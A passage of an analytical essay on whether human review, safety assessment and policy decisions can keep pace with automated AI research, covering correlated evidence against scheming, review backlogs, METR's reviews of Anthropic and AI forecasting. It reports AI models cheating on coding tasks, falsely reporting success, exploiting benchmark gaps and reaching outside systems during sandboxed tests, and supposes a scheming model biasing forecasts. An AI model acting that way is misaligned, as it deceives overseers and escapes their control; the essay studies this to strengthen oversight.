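Human research also contains errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot. They consider agents that gradually take over the whole research process. The proposal examined here is more cautious because it restricts AI to checkable work, which addresses some of the five reasons better than others.

**Arguments people can't follow.** A safety argument for a very capable system may rely on concepts that no person understands. People can mostly avoid this problem by writing the argument themselves. They could still use a proof they can't follow, for example, of the Unique Games Conjecture, as long as they understand what the theorem states and why it matters for safety.

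**Optimization pressure.** Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. If a proof checker or a benchmark judges the work instead, this reason still applies in a different form. An agent gains nothing by persuading a reviewer, but it can still gain by exploiting gaps in the benchmark, as some agents tried to do in both of Anthropic's 2026 experiments. Bowkis and colleagues also cite company tests from spring 2026 that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

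**Alien mistakes.** An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer is unlikely to look for it. Restricting agents to checkable work doesn't prevent this mistake, because the test would still run without errors and produce a worthless score.

**Correlated errors.** Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so one error can recur throughout their research. Using several unrelated systems should help. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas than older-style models without a reasoning step, whose ideas were similar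 to one another. But no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that a suspected effect doesn't exist). If agents rarely set out to show that a safety method does nothing, their combined results will look too favourable.

**Volume.** More studies mean more hidden connections between them and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. This is probably the most serious of the five for the proposal, because its whole reason for using AI is to produce many checkable results.

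### Ten papers and one assumption

People can also go wrong by combining sound studies badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks very low. But they might all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, such as the "persona selection model", in which training mainly picks out one of the characters a language model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers lose their value as evidence.

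Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before reading the papers, people think there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. The agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent would have managed this with probability (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand, and the chance that the agent is scheming falls to

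0.2 × 0.001 / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%

Now suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming agent passes every test. The probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is then 0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1, or about 0.101. The same formula now gives a 2.5% chance of scheming. People who treated the papers as independent would be 99.98% confident that the agent is safe when they should be 97.5% confident, so they would understate the risk by a factor of 100.

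| Evidence | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| No papers | 20% |
| Ten independent papers | 0.02% |
| Ten papers on one assumption | 2.5% |
| A hundred papers on the same assumption | 2.4% |
| Five papers on each of two unrelated assumptions | 0.4% |
| Ten papers on one assumption, after other work cuts the doubt about it to 1% | 0.3% |

Adding ninety more papers of the same kind barely reduces the risk estimate. Splitting the original ten between two unrelated assumptions cuts it to a sixth, and successfully investigating the shared assumption cuts it slightly more. A research manager with cheap agents should therefore spend human time on finding out what the studies have in common, and have the agents gather evidence that would fail for different reasons.

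Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training the current models received, and tests of the finished models. Each argument alone supports only a verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger combined verdict is reasonable if the arguments are largely independent. But the report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could make both the tests of the current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones misleading.

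Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where specialists use Bayesian networks to record how each uncertainty depends on others. This helps with connections someone has noticed. Other connections may show up only across a whole group of papers, not between any two of them, and they can change suddenly. For example, if the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out fails at once.

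### How review queues grow

Scientists in other fields already produce ideas faster than they can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers also reported spending substantial time checking AI output.

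The comparison with AI safety is imperfect. Physical experiments slow down many sciences, and AI doesn't speed them up much, but most alignment experiments run on computers, so agents can run them. A safety team is therefore more likely to have a backlog of uninterpreted results than of untested ideas.

People may respond by checking only some of the output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of more than half a million messages from academic scientists, found that the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. They did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The figure excludes any checking they did outside the chat, so they didn't necessarily accept the other two thirds unread.

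A simple calculation shows how quickly a backlog can build up. Suppose automation raises a team's output from 10 studies a month to 27, the same 2.7-fold speed-up as in the 100-hour study, and its senior reviewers can properly assess 12. The backlog grows by 15 a month. After a year 180 studies are waiting, which is 15 months of work. More generally, if *a* studies arrive each month and people can review *r*, then after *t* months

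backlog = (*a* − *r*) × *t*

waiting time = (*a*/*r* − 1) × *t*

Delays also appear before the reviewers reach their limit. If studies arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from arrival to finished review is 1/(*r* − *a*) months, by a standard formula. With a capacity of 12 studies a month, the average is half a month for 10 arrivals, one month for 11, and five months for 11.8. A team that keeps its reviewers busy all the time will therefore wait a long time for their conclusions.

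STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, works to a deadline. It received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. The organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if they did nothing, because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The STOC list for 2027 has 1,665 papers.

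The STOC call for papers gives the 99 members of the programme committee 13 weeks, from 2 November to 1 February. If every paper needs three reviews, each member has about 50 to do, or nearly four a week. With 800 papers, each member would have about 24 in total. Outside reviewers will do some of them, but the committee can't postpone the rest until the next year, so each paper will probably get less attention. A safety team with a fixed release date is in the same position. It may have no visible backlog on the day of the decision only because the reviewers skimmed.

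### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

METR's review of Anthropic's August report is a useful example of the best current human-led assessment. The report is 186 pages long, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and it raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines whether Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of mid-July.

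Their best guess was that it was. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the assessment methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

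So the reviewers could reasonably judge what the models were able to do, which people can partly measure, but could not determine whether the models were misaligned. Their conclusion is therefore temporary. An argument for safety based on limited ability weakens with each more capable model, and nothing in the review could replace it.

The review appeared on 20 October, 67 days after Anthropic published the report and 97 days after the date the report covers. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight", so most of that time was probably not spent on analysis. Among METR's other reviews of Anthropic, one of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 came out 29 days after the version it examined, and one of another section of the August report took 83 days. Each of these reviews covers one kind of risk at one company.

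Limited access may explain part of the uncertainty. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Under better terms that the company announced in mid-October, six METR staff received almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their risk analysis, according to Kanehiro Akinai's 2026 report in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*.

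METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, but this greater access did not remove the uncertainty. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily check these judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

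Human reviewers are worth having. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small to show much about the overall risk. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since. Its October review also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Both verdicts may well have been correct, but they depended heavily on the reviewers' own overall judgement.

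Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Reviewers who share assumptions with the people they review may overlook the same things, so METR's agreement is weaker evidence than that of a fully independent group. These ties don't make METR's findings wrong, and the October review was not flattering.

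### Ways to cope with too much output

The simplest response is to review a random sample, which catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If an agent has made the same mistake in half of its studies, five random checks will include at least one faulty study 97% of the time, so AI systems' tendency to repeat errors makes those errors easier to catch. But if reviewers check 300 studies and find nothing wrong, they can only be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. In a set of 5,000, nearly 50 could still be faulty, and the safety assessment may depend on one of them. Sampling also can't catch faults that reviewers are unable to recognize.

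People can also sample from the wrong set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a group of transcripts that the search had missed, so reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found it. Staff noticed the missing group only while collecting material for METR.

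Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. At five minutes per flagged transcript, human review would have taken about 380 years of full-time work, so AI review was the only realistic option. But it meant relying on Claude to notice misbehaviour by other Claude models.

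A team can instead try to rely on fewer, more informative studies. If an AI picks out the most important papers, people still have to trust its judgement about what is important, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. They suggest a more ambitious method called compactification. An agent periodically produces a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A separate agent reads only these and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions indicate a better summary. People can then examine this small set of studies closely.

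This proposal for future research has an obvious weakness. If the original papers all share a false assumption, a summary that shares it too will predict their conclusions very well. A high score would then show that the summary is faithful to the research, even though the research is wrong. People could instead look for a decisive experiment on the shared assumption, which the ten-papers example suggests would be the most valuable use of their time. But someone has to identify the assumption first, and for many questions about future systems no decisive experiment exists.

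The remaining option is to limit output. STOC now allows each author at most five submissions. It also requires authors to put their names on their papers, make the papers public and submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A safety team could similarly require a researcher to explain and defend every agent-produced result before it goes into a safety assessment. This takes human time, but it stops people from passing on results they don't understand.

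Limiting each author's submissions doesn't necessarily limit the total. STOC received more papers than the top of its forecast range even with the new rule, though it might have received even more without the rule. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers each, or one if they were new to the field's main conferences, and its submissions still rose from 20,000 to 60,000. A safety team has more control because it can run fewer agents. But if the team in the earlier example accepts only the 12 studies a month that its reviewers can assess, it produces only 20% more than the ten it managed before automation. The agents could still raise the quality of those 12 by trying many approaches and submitting the best, if the score they use to choose is a good one.

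## Making strategy and policy decisions in time

After a sound safety assessment, someone still has to decide whether to release a model with that level of risk. This decision combines questions that people answer in quite different ways.

### The parts of a release decision

Suppose a company has built a model that is much better at biology and computer security than its previous one, and its managers must decide whether to release it. They can measure some of what they need to know, such as how often the safeguards block a fixed set of harmful requests, or how much the model helps a novice with a laboratory task. They have to forecast other things, such as whether someone will publish a reliable way around the safeguards within three months. Nobody can check that forecast when the managers make their decision, but people can later compare it with what happened.

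The managers still have to choose how large a chance of serious harm to accept in return for the model's benefits. They also have to choose whose interests count, since many of the people a misused model could hurt will never be its customers. No measurement or later event can show that they chose correctly.

Better forecasts don't remove the choice, as a small calculation shows. Suppose release brings a benefit *B* and has a probability *p* of causing a harm *L*. By expected value, release is worthwhile if *p* is below *B*/*L*. Two managers agree that *p* is 0.5%. One thinks the harm would be 100 times as large as the benefit, so she accepts any risk below 1% and votes to release. The other thinks it would be 1,000 times as large, so he accepts only risks below 0.1% and votes against. A better forecast would end their disagreement only if it moved *p* above 1% or below 0.1%. People outside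 the company might reject the formula because it lets gains to customers make up for losses to strangers.

| Part of the decision | Example | What AI tools can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How often do the safeguards fail? | Run the tests and look for new failures | Decide what the tests show about real use |
| Forecasts | Will anyone defeat the safeguards within three months? | Give a probability, backed by a record of past forecasts | Ask the question and define what would count |
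| Choices | What chance of serious harm is acceptable? | Set out considerations and point out inconsistencies | Choose |

Measurement can also become insufficient early on. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it could judge what the models were able to do but not whether they were misaligned.

Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* describes several designs that could help with the choices. "Deep briefing" would give a decision-maker a short account of the main trade-offs, with more detail on request. "Reflection scaffolding" would ask probing questions and push back, and "guardian angels" would warn people who are about to do something they could seriously regret. These are design sketches, so nobody knows yet how much they would improve a real decision. A briefing would save time for a manager with a long risk report to read, but it would also give whoever built the tool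 some influence over the decision, because readers can't easily notice what a summary leaves out. Asking two unrelated systems for briefings, one arguing for release and one against, would be an easy precaution.

### How good AI forecasting has become

AI has improved most at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026 the questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, and does the same for the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions.

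For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where each probability is the one that the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −15.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the professionals by 20.03 points a question. On yes-or-no questions, a gap of that size means the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. In summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, equivalent to about 0.3% more probability (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935).

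The change was also sudden. The bots trailed by 11.3 and 8.9 points in the last two quarters of 2024 and by 17.7 in early 2025, so the gap was growing until the middle of that year. By spring 2026, it was 1.25 points. In mid-2025, planners who expected people to stay ahead had four seasons of data to support them, but they were wrong within a year.

The professionals still have some advantages. In the spring they did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, and the averages were close only because the bots tended to win by larger margins. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 summer bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so a company would do better using a few systems with good records than a large crowd of them.

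Other comparisons give similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and that extending them to today gets less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. It doesn't affect the Metaculus results, for which the professionals make new forecasts each season. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) takes back his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, though he now works with an AI forecasting company. In late August he found bots in five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both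 bots and people. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second.

So the managers can now get near-term forecasts about as good as a professional team's, but they would be getting them from general AI. According to its maker, the bot that won the spring tournament calls several general language models and news services. A system that returns only a probability has few ways to do harm. But if the question is about the release of a model it runs on, that model would have a reason to bias the answer if it were scheming, and a good record of forecasting Tesla deliveries is no evidence that it wouldn't.

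### What forecasts leave open

In these tournaments, people do much of the work before a bot starts. The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots contains the question, background information, the exact criteria for deciding the answer, the fine print and a summary of the news. The bot then considers how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no, before giving a probability.

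No one gives the managers a list of the questions they should ask. They might ask for excellent forecasts of attempts to get round the safeguards but never ask whether the model will make ordinary fraud much cheaper. An AI could suggest questions, probably including some they had missed, but which ones deserve attention still depends on which outcomes the managers care about.

The most important forecasts are also the hardest to score. To decide whether to release a model, a company needs one forecast of what happens if it releases the model and another of what happens if it waits. The company will do only one of these, so the forecast for the other can never be scored.

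Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to score. Suppose 99 separate events, as many as there were shared questions in the spring tournament, each have a 1% chance of happening. A careful forecaster says 1% every time, and a reckless one says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance (0.99^99) that none of the events happens, in which case the reckless forecaster gets the better score. Such a tournament could easily reward someone who understates every risk tenfold, and an error of that size is enough to change the vote of the stricter manager in the earlier example.

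These problems would shrink if AI forecasters built up long track records on questions about AI incidents, including small, frequent ones. The two managers would still disagree, because their disagreement is not about the forecast.

### Better judgement and the right to decide

There are two separate arguments for keeping strategy and policy decisions with people. One is that people have better judgment about them than AI does. The other is that people are entitled to make them, whether or not their judgment is better.

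Africa applies a version of the competence argument to research strategy. He expects senior people with good judgement to become more valuable as AI makes carrying out research cheaper. He forecast that AI's own judgement would not suddenly improve within 18 months, a period that ends around September 2027.

An obvious weakness of the argument is that it depends on a comparison that can change, as the forecasting results show. Human performance may also be easy to beat. Carlsmith includes futurism and political debate among the fields where people have a weak record, and AI strategy draws on both.

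Human judgement might even get worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people learn to check AI partly by doing routine work themselves. When AI takes over that work, people stop gaining this experience and become worse at checking, which the paper calls the "missing junior loop". Simulated practice can replace some of the lost experience. In the model, alignment also decays exponentially if people stop overseeing AI altogether while a gap remains between what AI can do and what people can measure. These results are theoretical and have no data behind them, but they suggest that managers could benefit from regularly working through past release decisions without AI advice and comparing their reasoning with what happened.

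The authority argument doesn't depend on who is cleverer. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the idea that knowing better makes someone the rightful ruler the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat without having the right to make the patient eat it. If Estlund is right, an AI could become far better than people at policy and still have no right to make it. He does require a democratic procedure to do better than chance, so human judgement has to reach some minimum standard, but it doesn't have to be better than the AI's.

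Other philosophers tie authority more closely to judging well. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act on their own reasons better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. That could eventually justify obeying an AI, although Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) argues that people have a right not to have incompetent decision-makers force high-stakes decisions on them. Somebody harmed by a badly judged release could fairly complain that the people who approved it ignored a better judge.

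The strongest reply to Raz and Brennan is probably the practical one that people would need good evidence that an AI judges policy better, and has no aims of its own, before its judgment could give it any authority. For the reasons above, no scoring system can provide that evidence for choices about acceptable risk. The authority argument is therefore a safer basis for a long-lasting rule than the competence argument, which needs checking again every few months.

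The right people can still make a bad decision. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) concludes that a fair procedure for choosing whose values count helps to settle whom an AI system should serve, but leaves other sources of misalignment in place, such as companies' incentives, unequal resources and secrecy. For example, a legislature could approve an AI system's release by a fair vote but rely on misleading information from the company.

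The two arguments also imply different amounts of human work. People have to judge each case if they must decide because they judge better, but if they must decide because they are entitled to, they can set limits, check whether others keep to them, and change them. Parliaments do this when they pass a drug safety law and leave individual approvals to an agency. An AI could similarly apply a limit on risk that people had chosen, as long as they could overrule the AI.

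However, the authority argument gives little support to the managers in the example, because the people who would bear much of the risk didn't appoint them and can't remove them. The argument better supports decisions by elected governments and international bodies, which are much slower than a company.

### How long institutions take

New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, will take nearly 22 months to go from proposal to effect, which is fairly quick. Lawmakers introduced it in March 2025, and both houses passed it just over three months later, in June. The governor negotiated changes and signed it just over six months after that, in December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives everyone about a year to prepare.

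The best bots trailed professional forecasters by 20 points when the legislature passed the act. By the time the act takes effect, the bots will have been roughly level with the professionals for at least two seasons.

California took 23 months to bring a similar law, SB 53, into effect, counting from the introduction of a stricter bill in February 2024. The governor vetoed that bill, then signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. California seems to have been faster only if the vetoed bill is left out.

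Illinois goes further than either state by requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers. The governor signed the law in July 2026 and most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At least 17 months will pass between the signing and the first required audit. Some of that delay is useful, because auditors need methods and trained staff, and METR's experience suggests that good methods don't exist yet.

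International agreement is usually even slower. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A recent precedent makes that deadline look optimistic. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create an international scientific panel on AI, but the General Assembly did not adopt its terms until August 2025, 11 months later, even though the panel is purely advisory. A framework with oversight would affect national security and large companies, and countries would still have to implement it after agreeing on it.

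A company can act much faster, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model without waiting for any law. It can reverse such a decision just as quickly.

Institutions are slow to make rules but can apply existing ones quickly. Once the RAISE Act is in force, large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Managers deciding whether to release a model can also set rules in advance. While the model is still in training and before the tests begin, they can take the time to agree on how much risk they will accept and which results would stop the release. This also makes it harder to adjust the limit to fit the results. It works less well for kinds of danger that nobody thought of, which managers would most need time to debate.

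### Whether institutions are the main limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that institutions also limit the research itself. It argues that structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than intelligence does, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. The paper criticizes what it calls the "big" claim, that a shortage of capable researchers holds alignment back, so more capable AI will speed up alignment work as fast as it increases the risks. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

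Institutional capacity can include staff, access to models, procedures for checking research, and the power to act on the results. Outside AI safety, *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) similarly proposes as a general rule that AI raises productivity in proportion to its abilities only where organizations can absorb it. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) expects clinical trials and regulation to limit medical progress more than ever, however much is spent on speeding up laboratory research.

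The legislative dates support the paper on one point, since none of the laws above went from first proposal to effect within 12 months. Outside reviews are faster, but METR's October reviews of Anthropic took two to three months. At that pace, one team could complete only two to six in sequence during the critical period. If such a period comes, people will have to rely mostly on the laws, reviewers and procedures they already have.

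The argument seems too broad as an account of all alignment research, though. In the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents reduced ten measured failures within 48 hours each. Better research ability was enough, without any new institution. A defender of the paper could reply that the agents relied on benchmarks that a research community had spent years building, and Chen and colleagues do say that people must keep revising benchmarks as models improve and the tests become too easy. Even so, capable agents made a large difference at a company that already had the benchmarks.

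The comparison with medicine also has limits, since most alignment experiments don't have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. The remaining delays come more from people needing to agree on what a result means and what to do next.

A bigger problem for the argument is that some work may be held back by a lack of ways to check it, rather than by a lack of intelligence or institutions. Cotton-Barratt thinks conceptual research is hard to automate because it has no verifiable standard for progress. Bowkis and colleagues describe how a programme could produce a convincing safety assessment with errors that neither people nor agents notice. A well-funded laboratory with independent auditors could make the same mistake if the auditors had no better methods. Anthropic's October agreement with METR is a small test of this. It removed an institutional barrier by giving outside reviewers nearly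 the same access as the company's own staff, but the reviewers were still unsure how to combine the evidence.

People who stress institutions also disagree about whether to invest less in technical work. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, the researcher Stephen Casper criticises AI companies and their allies for focusing too much on alignment. He accepts that technical solutions should exist, just as laboratories that handle dangerous viruses should have good containment. A critic answers that some people should make containment cheap and easy to use while others press laboratories to adopt it and argue against the most dangerous experiments. This division of labour seems right, since a rule requiring containment achieves little if nobody can build it.

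It is also unclear whether better institutions would be enough. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions, or any close to them. Geoffrey Irving, whose debate method depends on people being able to judge AI arguments, strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, adding reviewers and passing better laws would help mainly by making it easier to stop.

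The paper's claim fits decisions better than research. For a release, the facts and forecasts are becoming easy to produce, but people with the authority to make the choice about risk still have to make it. A research programme could find out what limits it by recording how long each finished study waits before anyone acts on it, and why. If studies wait for a signature or for access to a model, the programme needs more institutional capacity. If reviewers have the time and access but still can't agree on what a study shows, hiring more of them won't help much, and the money should go into better methods for judging safety.

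## Comparing human work with the pace of general AI

People who keep conceptual research, review and policy decisions for themselves have deadlines set by whoever is building general AI. They keep pace if they finish the human-led work that each new generation of AI needs before anyone builds or uses that generation. They can work more slowly than an AI and leave deep questions open, as long as they answer the ones that matter for the next system in time.

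### What people have to finish, and by when

The time people take depends on how much work there is and how much of it has to happen in sequence. Suppose a generation needs *W* person-years of judgement, *N* people share the work, and tools make each of them *k* times as fast. Suppose also that the longest chain of steps that must follow one another takes *S* years. Then

time needed ≥ the larger of *W*/(*N* × *k*) and *S*

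and people keep pace only if the time needed is no longer than the interval between generations.

Suppose each generation of AI needs 300 person-years of human safety work, and 200 people work at twice their normal speed. They finish in 300/400 of a year, or nine months. That is soon enough if a new generation arrives every year, but three months late if one arrives every six months. If the work includes four insights that each take three months and build on the one before, it takes at least a year, however many people do it.

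| Situation | Time needed | Yearly generations | Six-monthly generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, no fixed sequence | 9 months | In time | 3 months late |
| 300 people, no fixed sequence | 6 months | In time | Just in time |
| 200 people, four insights in sequence | 12 months | Just in time | 6 months late |
| 2,000 people, four insights in sequence | 12 months | Just in time | 6 months late |

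Hiring helps only when the amount of work is the problem, and even then it is slow. At the safety field's recent growth rate of about 21% a year, going from 200 people to 300 takes just over two years.

Unfinished work also piles up. If a new generation of AI arrives every six months, the 200 people complete 200 of the 300 person-years of work on each generation before the next arrives. If the unfinished work still matters, after three generations they are behind by 300 person-years, which is a full generation's work.

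Later generations may need fewer than 300 person-years, though, because some judgements can be reused. A sound definition of deception, for example, could work for several generations. If half of all the judgements carry over, each new generation needs only 150 person-years, and the same people finish in four and a half months. Other judgements soon go out of date. METR based its October verdict on Anthropic's models mainly on the models' limited abilities, and people have to make that argument again for every stronger model.

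People also face two deadlines for each generation. They have to decide what the training should aim for before it starts, and they have to judge the finished model after training ends but before the company starts using it. Suppose 100 of the 300 person-years concern the finished model, and the company starts using it two months after training ends. The 200 people need three months for that part, so they miss the deadline even with yearly generations. "Use" includes use inside the company, where a new model may write code and run experiments long before any customer sees it.

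### How fast general AI is improving

For safety work, a new generation begins when the argument that the last system was safe no longer covers the next one. Product names are a poor guide to when this happens. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), but they would not each need 300 person-years of fresh judgement.

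The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that time horizons on its tasks, which are largely about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

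A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. That is much faster than the 21% growth in safety staff, but the two numbers measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that people can't keep up. A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can do, so a model with a ten-hour horizon doesn't produce ten times as much research as one with a one-hour horizon. Doubling the number of people in safety also doesn't necessarily let the field answer questions that are twice as hard.

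Whether people can keep pace depends on how much AI can improve before they need a new safety argument. If they need one each time the horizon grows fourfold, they have 7.2 months, which is too short for the nine months of work in the example. They would finish in time if an argument lasted until the horizon had grown tenfold, which takes a year. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between dangers.

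Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same improvement in AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range the assumption held fairly well. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Because a doubling today represents more improvement than one did when horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes, the early years may be a poor guide to how long a safety argument will last.

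The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the date at which AI reaches a given level by only about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

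A bigger problem is that real research is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that convert a model's general benchmark scores into a METR time horizon. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real research followed the same trend with a delay, gaps of that size would put it about a year and a half behind. But Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the estimates, so the delay may be getting longer.

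OpenAI's own figures are mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents, without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). The 46% success rate puts the ordinary 50% horizon for this work at a few hours at most, far below 27 hours.

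AI is also weaker at the kind of work the proposal keeps for people. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and the sudden gains in forecasting are a reason not to count on a long delay.

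### Whether capabilities research waits for people too

Progress in general AI also depends on people who choose experiments and interpret results. As long as it does, Amdahl's law limits capabilities research as well as safety research, and safety researchers get more time.

The clearest evidence of such a limit comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The report finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also finds that AI is automating some components while people remain involved.

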